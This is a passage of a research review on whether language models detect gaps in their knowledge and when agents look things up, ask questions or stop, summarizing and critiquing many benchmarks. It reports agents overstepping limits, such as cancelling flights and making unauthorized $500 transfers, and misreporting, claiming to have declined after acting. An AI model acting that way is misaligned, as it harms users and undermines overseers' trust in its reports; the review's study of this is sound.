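A model may be able to predict labels calculated from its activations without having any access to those activations. Singh and colleagues found this problem in two earlier studies. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B saw sentences about people's actions, each with a label calculated from the model's activations, and had to predict the labels of new sentences. A simple classifier that saw only the input, before the network had processed it, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues calculated the labels from a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

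The other study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, bears more directly on knowledge gaps. Its prompts contradicted facts the models knew, for example by giving the wrong city for where someone had worked. The models then had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their activations represented the true answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as the person and the false city, were right 50% and 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on how common the names are. A model could use the same cue to judge whether it knows something.

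Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without an injection. But a model might notice that something is odd without specifically detecting a change to its activations. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials with a misleading prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but did not change its activations. The table shows how often three of the models reported an injected thought when their only options were an injection or nothing.

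| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection over four times as often after a misleading prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which were best at detecting real injections, also mistook misleading prompts for injections. Adding "prompt manipulation" as a third choice didn't solve the problem. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40% of real injections but attributed 38% of them to the prompt.

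There are reasonable replies to this. For these models, Singh and colleagues report injections in very early layers, such as layer 2 of Llama 3.1 70B, because detection worked best there. An injection that early is much like a change to the input, so it may be unusually hard to distinguish from a prompt. Lindsey injected concepts about two thirds of the way through the network. In one of his tests, he injected a concept while Claude models read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the concept and also copy the sentence exactly, so they didn't simply confuse the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on those models.

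An injection can also make small models more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B and replaced the yes-or-no question by asking models which of several sentences had been altered internally. Models with at least 2 or 3 billion parameters did better than chance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the text the same and asked which of ten positions had received the injection. Gemma 3 12B chose the right position 84% of the time for one set of concepts and 18% for another, compared with 10% for guessing. Neither a general tendency to say yes nor anything in the text can produce that result. These models therefore have some privileged access to their internal states, although a mechanism that only detects unusual activity could be enough to provide it.

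In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a more practical standard. A process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They imagine a researcher who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

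Song and colleagues use the example of a language model's temperature setting, which controls the randomness of its output. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) had treated a model's correct report of this setting as a simple form of introspection. Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

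### What a warning needs

An agent needs a reliable warning, whether or not it comes from introspection. If an outside classifier predicts the agent's errors as well as the agent's own signals do, the harness can use the classifier instead. But a warning inferred from surface cues will probably fail when a question looks familiar and the model doesn't know the answer.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes how such cues can inflate a predictor's score. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B got most questions right in some subjects and most wrong in others, so a predictor could score well just by recognizing the subject. Predictors that relied heavily on such shortcuts did worse on new kinds of questions.

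Researchers could test the prediction with pairs of questions that look equally easy, such as the birth dates of two equally famous people, where the model knows only one of the answers. If the model's warnings separate these pairs better than a classifier that sees only the questions, they must draw on information private to the model. The closest test so far used questions on which Ashuach and colleagues' models disagreed, and even the probes barely separated right answers from wrong ones there. More encouragingly, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes beat text-only classifiers on several new kinds of factual question, but the researchers didn't match the questions for familiarity.

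A model could also fail this test by relying on a separate model of itself instead of introspecting on its activations. Lindsey concludes that a model can answer questions about its knowledge this way, because the known-entity circuit seems to be separate from the parts of the network that retrieve facts about the name. Such a self-model would usually be right, but it could indicate that the model knows a fact it can't retrieve.

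Even accurate introspection wouldn't catch every gap. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Chi and colleagues, who found that a model's internal states look the same when it recalls a false association as when it recalls a true one. A model could therefore be correct in reporting that it remembers something clearly, even though the memory is false. If Gemini's belief about TEA was of this kind, introspection would only have confirmed it.

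## Experiments on when agents look things up

An agent with a search engine or a database doesn't need to have a fact stored in its weights, as long as it looks the fact up before relying on it. Researchers can therefore test whether an agent notices gaps in its knowledge by recording when it uses these tools, without asking how sure it is.

Tool underuse means acting without a necessary lookup, as when the coding agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume without reading its identifier. Tool overuse means calling a tool without good reason, such as searching the web for the capital of France. Under the lookup rule given earlier, a call is worthwhile when the gain in reliability justifies the resources it uses. The same search can therefore be overuse for a well-informed model but worthwhile for a weaker one. Most experiments use simpler criteria, and the choice substantially affects the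 results.

### From fixed triggers to trained decisions

Early systems used fixed rules to decide when to retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, and proposed using it only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. FLARE, from the same year, had the model draft its next sentence and retrieved documents if any token in the draft had a low probability. Self-RAG trained a model to request retrieval and grade the results by outputting special markers. Since 2025, researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning to teach models when to search. Search-R1, a common starting point, rewards the model based only on its final answer.

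That reward doesn't penalize lookups, so the lookup rule favors calling a tool whenever it raises the chance of a right answer, however slightly. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train models to solve math problems with a Python interpreter. Calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8 in a model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers deducted 0.05 points for each call in a correct solution, the average across three tests fell from 5.1 calls to 1.7, and accuracy dropped by about one percentage point.

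A flat charge per call discourages necessary and unnecessary calls alike. Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, tried to make searching depend on the model's own judgment. At each step of training, a separate query asks the model whether it can answer the question confidently, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A step counts as consistent if the model answers when "Yes" is likelier or searches when "No" is. The reward is

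correct × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent steps)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer earns nothing. On seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 45.4% right with 1.74 searches per question, compared with 39.6% and 2.61 searches for Search-R1.

The consistency reward seems to have reduced searches without improving the answers. When Qi and colleagues removed it from a smaller model, accuracy stayed about the same (41.9% compared with 41.7%), but searches rose from 1.60 to 2.14 per question. Because the reward is for agreement between judgment and action, a model could in principle earn it by changing its judgment to fit the action.

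### Judging the need for a tool and acting on it

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, measured the judgment and the action separately in 18 models. (This is a different group from the one behind *AwarenessBench*.) They call the method KAPRO and the dataset KAware. It has 1,076 tasks:

- 310 external tasks, which require a tool, for instance to get live data or send an email
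- 398 internal tasks, such as translation or summarizing, which a language model should manage alone
- 368 hybrid tasks that combine the two, such as asking for the capital of France and today's weather there

Each model faced every task twice. In the first test it saw the task and the available tools, couldn't use them, and had to mark each one as essential or not. In the second it simply received the task, with the tools available. If X is the set of tools that a model marked or used, and T is the set the task requires, the score is

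|X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

A model that needs only the weather tool but also calls an encyclopedia scores 1/2 because of overuse, and one that needs two tools but calls only one of them scores 1/2 because of underuse. On internal tasks T is empty, so a model scores 1 if it calls no tools and 0 if it calls any.

The joint score is the harmonic mean of the judging score a and the acting score b, or 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either one is low. Six of the models did as follows (all figures are percentages):

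| Model | External: judging | External: acting | Internal: judging | Internal: acting | Internal: joint score | Internal: tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.6 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0 | 93.9 | 68.1 | 32.7 | 44.2 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.2 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 38.8 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6 | 97.1 | 32.9 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 83.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 98.4 | 96.2 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 96.2 |
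| Qwen3-max | 98.8 | 95.9 | 13.3 | 18.6 | 15.5 | 96.0 |

On internal tasks, which require no tools, GPT-5 correctly judged that it needed none 94.2% of the time, but it avoided using them only 58.5% of the time. Qwen3-max passed 96.0% of the same tasks but had a joint score of 15.5, because it marked tools as essential and used them on most of the tasks. Success rates alone would not have shown these errors in judging when tools were needed and in using them.

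The high judging scores on external tasks mean little by themselves, because a model that marked every tool as essential would score close to 100 on those tasks. It would score 0 on internal tasks, for an average of about 50. The models in the table average from 56 (Qwen3-max) to 95 (GPT-5) for judging, but from 55 to 70 for acting. Some models can therefore tell the two kinds of task apart quite well when asked, but do so much less well when they act. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, since the researchers kept only tasks on which its trial run matched the label.

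Hybrid tasks led to both underuse and overuse. GPT-5 scored 86.0 for judging and 36.6 for acting, and lost 37 points to underuse and 27 to overuse.

Li and colleagues interpret the difference between judging and acting as a failure to act on self-knowledge, but the two prompts differ. The first asks whether a tool is "essential", while the second gives only the task and mentions no downside to using tools. A person who can do long division might still use a nearby calculator and say, without contradiction, that it wasn't essential.

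The labels are a bigger problem. A language model labeled each tool external if it did something language models inherently can't, such as reading private records or doing exact computation, and internal otherwise. Nobody checked whether each of the 18 models could do each internal task without help. Some of the tool calls counted as overuse may therefore have been sensible checks.

The pass rates support that suspicion. The nine models that used tools most often on internal tasks passed 83–96% of them, while six of the seven that used tools least passed only about 60%. This difference would have no obvious explanation if the tools had been useless. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but GPT-5.5 used more tools than GPT-5 and passed many more tasks.

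External tasks have the opposite weakness as a test of self-knowledge. No model's weights contain today's weather, so a model can tell from the kind of question that it needs a tool, without assessing what it knows.

### Comparing tool use with what a model knows

A better criterion for overuse is how well the model does without tools. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each math problem 1,024 times without tools, then counted their calls to the Python interpreter on the same problems. The models didn't call it less on problems they could reliably solve, which suggests they didn't know their limits. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls on problems that it solved more than 90% of the time unaided. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 both often made no calls on problems that they solved less than 20% of the time unaided.

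This is stronger evidence of poor tool decisions than KAware's, because it covers both unnecessary and missed tool use and draws on each model's own record. However, it comes from math, which depends more on correct calculation than on recalling facts. Zeng and colleagues also report that access to tools lowered accuracy on easy problems, for example from 99.3% to 95.0% for GPT-5.2. But they chose the easy problems using the same no-tool scores they then reported, so some of the drop comes from selecting problems the models had solved by luck.

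*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) likewise defines a model's true need for tools by comparing runs without tools to runs that always use them. It reports that models' stated need for a tool doesn't consistently predict whether they call one, and that how closely the two match varies by model.

*Search2Skill* (2026) describes four Qwen3 models that could either answer a science question directly or first search for missing knowledge. They chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong than on questions they got right. The models were therefore acting on some warning signal before they answered, though they may have been responding to how hard the question sounded.

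Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, audited five commercial products with their own web search. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs as far as they could tell, and 200 on widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the familiar ones. (The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku are unusable, because the software that recorded searches was faulty or unverified.)

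Part of this success came from the questions' wording. Over half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one of the familiar questions did. On news questions without such a cue, GPT-5 mini's search rate fell from 98% to 82% and Grok's from 99% to 77%. Those rates are still far above 1%, but the familiar questions were so easy that every model got at least 98.5% of them right unaided. The test therefore has few questions that look ordinary but that the model gets wrong, and those matter most.

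Mistral Small failed in a different way. It searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, and got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although it had a search tool. It seems to have detected many of the gaps in its knowledge and reported them without searching, which is a failure of control. The prompt may have contributed, since it instructed the model to search only for current information or for obscure facts it didn't know. Because of a coding error, GPT-5 mini never received that instruction.

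### Letting a router decide

If models don't act reliably on their own judgment, the harness can decide for them. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested this on 16 models. Wang first measured each model's accuracy on 5,000 questions in eight subjects, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning, and then gave the models tasks that each mixed two subjects.

The models were poor at predicting their success on mixed tasks. On 112 of these tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but its accuracy was below 54%. Their forecasts don't seem to account for the added risk of failure when both parts have to be right. Wang's summary measure, the forecast error on the mixed task minus the error on the first subject alone, ranged from 0.43 to 0.76, where 0 would mean that mixing subjects made no difference.

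In the main experiment, the models could do each part of a mixed task themselves, use a tool for it, or pass it on. Wang called a subject weak if the model's accuracy in it was below that model's own median. The "confident failure rate" is the share of weak-subject parts that the model did itself and got wrong.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own accuracy | 0.600 |
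| The model sees its own scores by subject | 0.605 |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction on how to act on them | 0.514 |
| An external router enforces the limits | 0.143 |

Wang concludes that showing models their scores doesn't help and that only an external constraint works. The data fit the first claim. Scores changed little, perhaps because they don't indicate how bad a mistake would be. The second claim is too strong, because adding an instruction cut the rate by about 15%, a statistically significant drop.

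The router's result follows partly from how the metric is defined. Passing a part on never counts as a failure, even if the model would have got it right, so a router that passed on everything would score zero. For the same reason, Wang reports a rate of exactly 0.0% in a separate analysis where the router takes every weak-subject part.

That analysis also compares the router with methods that pass on the individual questions a model is least confident about. When these methods passed on the same number of parts as the router, they left a rate of 30–32%. The comparison favors the router, because the metric counts only weak subjects and the router passes on only parts from those subjects.

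Overall success is a better guide. Wang estimates that if whoever receives the escalated parts gets half of them right, routing raises the share of correct parts from 37% to 47%. But the router passes on about half of all parts, and passing on half at random would already give

0.5 × 37% + 0.5 × 50% ≈ 44%

simply because the helper is more accurate than the models. Choosing the parts by subject therefore adds only about 4 percentage points. By the same estimates, the models would have got about 30% of the passed-on parts right and 45% of the ones they kept, so a subject is a rather weak signal of which answers will be wrong.

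The paper also calls for caution because it has a single author, most of the models it tests are old (such as Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Phi-4), and some of its figures disagree. The rates above give a 76% reduction, but a table comparing the benchmark with earlier work gives 62%, and a check that uses the main definition of a weak subject gives 53%. In the text, the highest failure rate without information is 0.937, but the results table lists 1.000 for DeepSeek V3. The router certainly reduced unaided failures in weak subjects, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

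### What a lookup does to confidence

After looking something up, an agent still has to decide whether it now knows enough. That decision depends on its estimate of p′, the probability in the lookup rule that it will be right after the lookup. An agent that overestimates p′ will stop checking too soon.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on the tool. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B without a tool, with a prompt to use one, and after reinforcement learning to use one. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings, so lower is better.

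| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (math) | Python | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | Python | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 (math) | Python | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. This is plausible, but the search tests all used factual questions and the code tests all used math, so the type of question could also explain the difference. The evidence comes from one small model, and its confidence in wrong answers was close to 90% even when it ran code.

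If the pattern holds for larger models, a search could strengthen a false belief. An agent that searched the web for the location of TEA in the original Pokémon games would probably find guides to the remakes, which would give it a location to check and make it more confident that the item existed in the original.

Xuan and colleagues also tried to train the overconfidence away. They first used the RLCR reward from Damani and colleagues, which greatly improved the model's calibration but lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions from 43.1% to 22.3%. The model may have learned to give up on hard questions, because with that reward an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success earns only 0.01 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero.

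Their replacement guarantees at least one point for any right answer. For a stated confidence q and a weight β, a right answer earns 1 + β(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one loses βq². If β is the same in both cases, the model still does best by stating its true chance p of being right, and its average reward is then

p + βp²

The attempt with a 10% chance now earns at least 0.10. With this reward, accuracy on Natural Questions was 45.5%. The calibration error (ECE) was 0.30, down from 0.53 when training for correct answers alone, and the AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.60.

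## Experiments on when agents stop or ask for help

Sometimes an agent needs information that is neither in its model's weights nor available through its tools, so it has to ask someone or stop. To test whether agents do this, researchers take a task that agents can do and damage it, for instance by deleting a requirement, removing a tool or adding an instruction that contradicts another.

Nearly all of these are task gaps, so the tests measure whether an agent notices that something the task depends on is missing and stops, rather than whether it recognizes gaps in its own knowledge. They are still useful evidence because they record what agents do and when, which most question-and-answer tests leave out.

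### Asking for missing details

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Experts planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. About 42% of the gaps are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one database question is about "quick pit stops" but doesn't define how quick a stop has to be. The rules excluded gaps that an experienced engineer could fill with a common default, such as three retries.

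The agent can ask a simulated human questions. A language model compares each question with the list of planted gaps and returns the exact answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

The main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that target a gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the questions resolve).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its score is

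2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 ≈ 14.5%

With five questions instead of 50, it would have scored 80%. The formula can also give a higher score for asking too few questions. An agent that resolves all five gaps with 15 questions scores 50%, while one that asks two good questions and guesses the rest scores 57%, although only the first has the information it needs to complete the task.

In the table, a task counts as done if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

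| Model | Database: told everything | Database: had to ask | Database: gaps found | Software: told everything | Software: had to ask | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

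The researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never pass without the missing information, so agents that missed gaps were bound to succeed much less often. An agent that finds 61% of the gaps will usually miss at least one in a database task. These tasks have about four gaps each, so an agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each gap would find all four in about 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, close to Claude's actual success rate of 39%.

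Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the database gaps when it could explore the database and its documentation, but only 11% when it had just the task description, so checking the plan once at the start would have missed most of them. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the description often contains both conflicting statements.

Trinh and colleagues also sorted more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without signs of doubt. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column called "economic_resilience", even though it had documentation showing that the production database had no such column. Claude more often recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The paper's figure of 45% for this comes from 9 of only 20 failures of one type, in runs where Claude had no way to ask. When it could ask, it did this in 8 of 20.

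The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to ask better questions. A question that targeted a gap earned 0.3 points, an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1, and at the end the model earned the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. If q is the chance that a question finds one, asking pays when

0.55q − 0.1(1 − q) > 0

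which means q above about 15%. The reward thus tolerates about five wasted questions for each useful one. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more precise questions, found more gaps and completed more tasks on 30 new ones. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and the reverse, though the gains were smaller.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. The transfer is decent evidence for this, since rules about databases wouldn't help with software. But every task in the benchmark has at least three gaps, so the model may also have learned that such tasks always call for questions. That habit would transfer too, and it would lead the model to ask needless questions when nothing is missing.

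Newer models do much better. GPT-5.5 completed 29% of all tasks and had an Ask-F1 of 53%. Scale Labs, which publishes the leaderboard, now lists GPT-6 Astra at 65.3 and Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7. Both scores are well above GPT-5.5's on either measure. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so training on similar tasks may account for some of the gain.

### Choosing which facts to ask about

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also tested models from the second half of 2026, with less encouraging results. It gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling shared rides or blending candy. The agent's records are incomplete or out of date, and a simulated operator knows the corrections. In one task, the records list 11:40 as a vehicle's return deadline, but today it must be back by 10:00.

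The records contain no sign of the change, so the agent can't notice it the way it could notice an undefined term. It has to work out which premises would change the plan if they were wrong, and ask about those. Of all these tests, this one is most like the search for TEA in Pokémon, where the false premise looked like any other premise. But here the false premise is in the records rather than in the model's weights.

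Tang and colleagues use optimization software to calculate whether a fact is worth asking about. For every possible plan, they take the larger of two losses, one if the fact holds and one if it doesn't. The fact's value is the smallest such figure that any plan can achieve:

value = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

This is zero when the same plan is best either way. In the candy task, once the other facts are known, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so asking about it is pointless. The true price of maltose, however, would change the best recipe. The researchers also added "twins", which are facts that sound as important as the useful ones but don't affect the best plan.

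| Model | Questions per task | First plans that couldn't work | Final plans that couldn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5–28% of their plans were unworkable. Before their first plan, the three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, which didn't matter, so they barely favored the useful facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on most of the larger tasks and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

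The test is harsher than real life in that the operator ignores general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher would probably answer. But people are less helpful than simulations when responding to a wrong plan. When 19 volunteers played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the correction, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. The simulated human in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark always gives the exact answer to a well-aimed question, so agents may recover less easily with real people.

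### Telling possible tasks from impossible ones

An agent that asks or stops too readily is of little use, so some researchers test both whether agents stop when they should and whether they proceed when they should. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built 263 pairs of tasks. (A different group wrote the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*.) The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes the second task wrong to carry out, such as removing a necessary tool or making two sources disagree.

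A pair counts only if the agent does the first task and declines the second, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Gemini did more of the tasks it should have done (90.5%, compared with Claude's 76.5%), but Claude declined more of those it should have declined (79.0%, compared with Gemini's 65.4%). Claude's greater caution is probably better for an agent with access to a bank account.

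Averaged across all the models, agents did the task correctly 80.6% of the time and declined correctly 59.1% of the time. If the two abilities were independent, agents would get both versions of a task right in about 0.806 × 0.591 = 48% of the pairs. They actually did so in 45.7%, so being able to do a task gave a model no advantage in recognizing the version it should decline.

The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly declined 58.5% of the tasks that involved such actions and 61.8% of those that only involved getting information. Under the earlier decision rule, an agent should need more certainty when a mistake would be worse. These models don't seem to have applied that rule, although they may have suspected that a simulated bank transfer was harmless.

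In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a method called FeasiGen to make tasks impossible automatically. They ran three strong models on each task, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. Reviewers checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that about 95% of those were impossible.

Cheng and colleagues told the models to judge first whether each task was feasible, and to reply "STOP" if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 still went ahead on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. This looks more like poor monitoring than poor control, since the instructions asked for the judgment directly. But in 91 of the 100 such cases the researchers read, the model answered directly without using any of the required tools. They suspect that models had memorized answers from these public benchmarks, so some models may have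 judged the tasks feasible without the missing tools.

Agents went ahead with far fewer impossible tasks when one model planned and another carried out the plan. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B went ahead with 57.8% of these tasks and GPT-OSS-120B with 24.3%. With Qwen planning and GPT-OSS executing, the rate was 2.6%, probably because a planner has to list the abilities a task needs before either model calls a tool. However, this comparison covers only impossible tasks, so a planner that stopped too readily would also have a low rate.

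(The paper describes the effect as an average fall from 54.6% to 17.5%, but those are the figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.5 as its planner. The averages of the figures in its tables are about 49% and 12%.)

Planning reveals a missing tool because the agent has the list of tools from the start. Planning would help less with the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, because the agent could find most of them only by exploring.

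### Noticing a blocker without acting on it

Chen and colleagues graded noticing and acting in the same run. In the result given earlier, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible command-line tasks but stopped properly in only 26. To get full credit, the agent had to:

1. identify the true obstacle,
2. avoid making up a result,
3. formally abandon the task by writing a particular file, and
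4. give the right obstacle as its reason.

In some of the 28 tasks that account for the difference, the agent may have reported the problem but not filed it correctly. The difference may therefore partly measure whether the agent followed the filing procedure.

The agent also had to write the file itself. In a separate condition, the harness could write the file based on the state of the environment, and the harness produced a valid one in 53 of the 64 tasks. The agent wrote none of those files. That result may be enough for someone who only wants impossible tasks to end safely, but it isn't evidence of control by the model.

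Chen and colleagues then tried to improve the harness without retraining the model. Over eight rounds, a second instance of GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the prompts, control flow and stopping rules, and the search kept the best version. On the 64 command-line tasks used for tuning, the share with full credit rose from 45% to 94%. The researchers didn't measure this score on new impossible command-line tasks, so the gain might not carry over to them.

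They did run that check on retail customer-service tasks. Tuning the harness raised the score from 42% to 61% on the tuning tasks, but on 32 unseen impossible tasks it stayed at 25%. On the matching feasible tasks, success fell from 59% to 28%. The agent never formally declined any of those feasible tasks, so the new harness must have made it worse at them in some other way. When the harness was also tuned for success on feasible tasks, success on those tasks stayed at 59% and the score on impossible ones was 31%. The rise from 25% to 31% is only two tasks, based on one run of each.

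The retail tests also distinguish monitoring from control quite well. In a separate query, the researchers asked the agent for the probability that each unseen task was feasible. After tuning for impossible tasks alone, the AUROC of these probabilities rose from 0.63 to 0.86, but the agent did not get better at stopping and did so properly in just 8 of 32 impossible tasks.

Asking the agent to reconsider sometimes helps. In the retail tasks, with the harness tuned for both kinds of task, one neutral request corrected 58% of wrong judgments about feasibility and turned 2.5% of right ones wrong. In the command-line tasks, no run that had failed to stop earned full credit after the request. The request also came only when the agent was about to finish, which could be too late if it had already taken an irreversible step.

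### Stopping too late

*Agentic Abstention*, by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), measures whether agents stop and how quickly. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts online shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks so that some become impossible. In some cases the problem is clear from the request, while in others the agent discovers it during the task, for example when a shop doesn't stock the item.

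*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) covers the same problem in coding, with 19,371 runs by eight model configurations. The researchers blocked software repairs, for instance by making the source code read-only. Where an agent needed outside help, 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence to show this, but 33.5% used up their entire budget anyway. Agents kept calling tools for dozens of steps after they had this evidence. Some may have collected it without ever realizing that they were stuck.

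When agents did escalate, they nearly always named the obstacle and the help they needed. But 35.7% of their requests only partly described what they had already done and checked, which the next person would need to know.

Continuing too long is often just wasteful. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, agents used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they failed at an impossible task as when they stopped early. The harm is greater when an agent changes something before it notices the problem. Liu and colleagues asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook, with contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left the traveler without a seat. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers even after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

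In the clearest cases, the agent took the action and then reported that it had declined. This happened in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have declined. The rate was higher for GPT-5.1, at about 10% on tasks that involved changing something. Overall, agents more often carried out the task without objection (19.7%).

Agents sometimes stop late because the evidence arrives late, but often they already have it. Among tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the decisive information. A harness could prevent some of these failures by requiring the agent to finish all read-only checks before taking any irreversible step. In the flight example, the agent would have had to find a suitable new seat before cancelling the old one.

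An agent can also fail to act on a warning it saw earlier. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where finishing would harm someone. Asked at the last step whether to proceed, the agents answered "STOP" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was on the current screen, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. These tasks concern harm, not missing information, but agents could fail to act on an earlier doubt about a premise in the same way. It would make sense for a harness to record such doubts and show them to the agent again before an irreversible step.

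### Where the designs agree

The benchmarks differ in what they remove and in how they treat an agent that stops or asks without need.

| Benchmark | What is missing or wrong | When the agent can notice | How the test catches needless stopping or asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | Details of the request | Mostly while exploring | Irrelevant questions lower Ask-F1 |
| Tang and colleagues | Corrections to the records | Only by asking | Twins reveal questions that don't matter |
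| Liu and colleagues | One element of the request, tools or environment | At the start or during the work | Each task has a version the agent should do |
| Cheng and colleagues | Necessary tools | At the start | The original tasks measure success, but not for the planner pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | Prerequisites, or requirements that can't all hold | At the start or during the work | Each task has a feasible counterpart |

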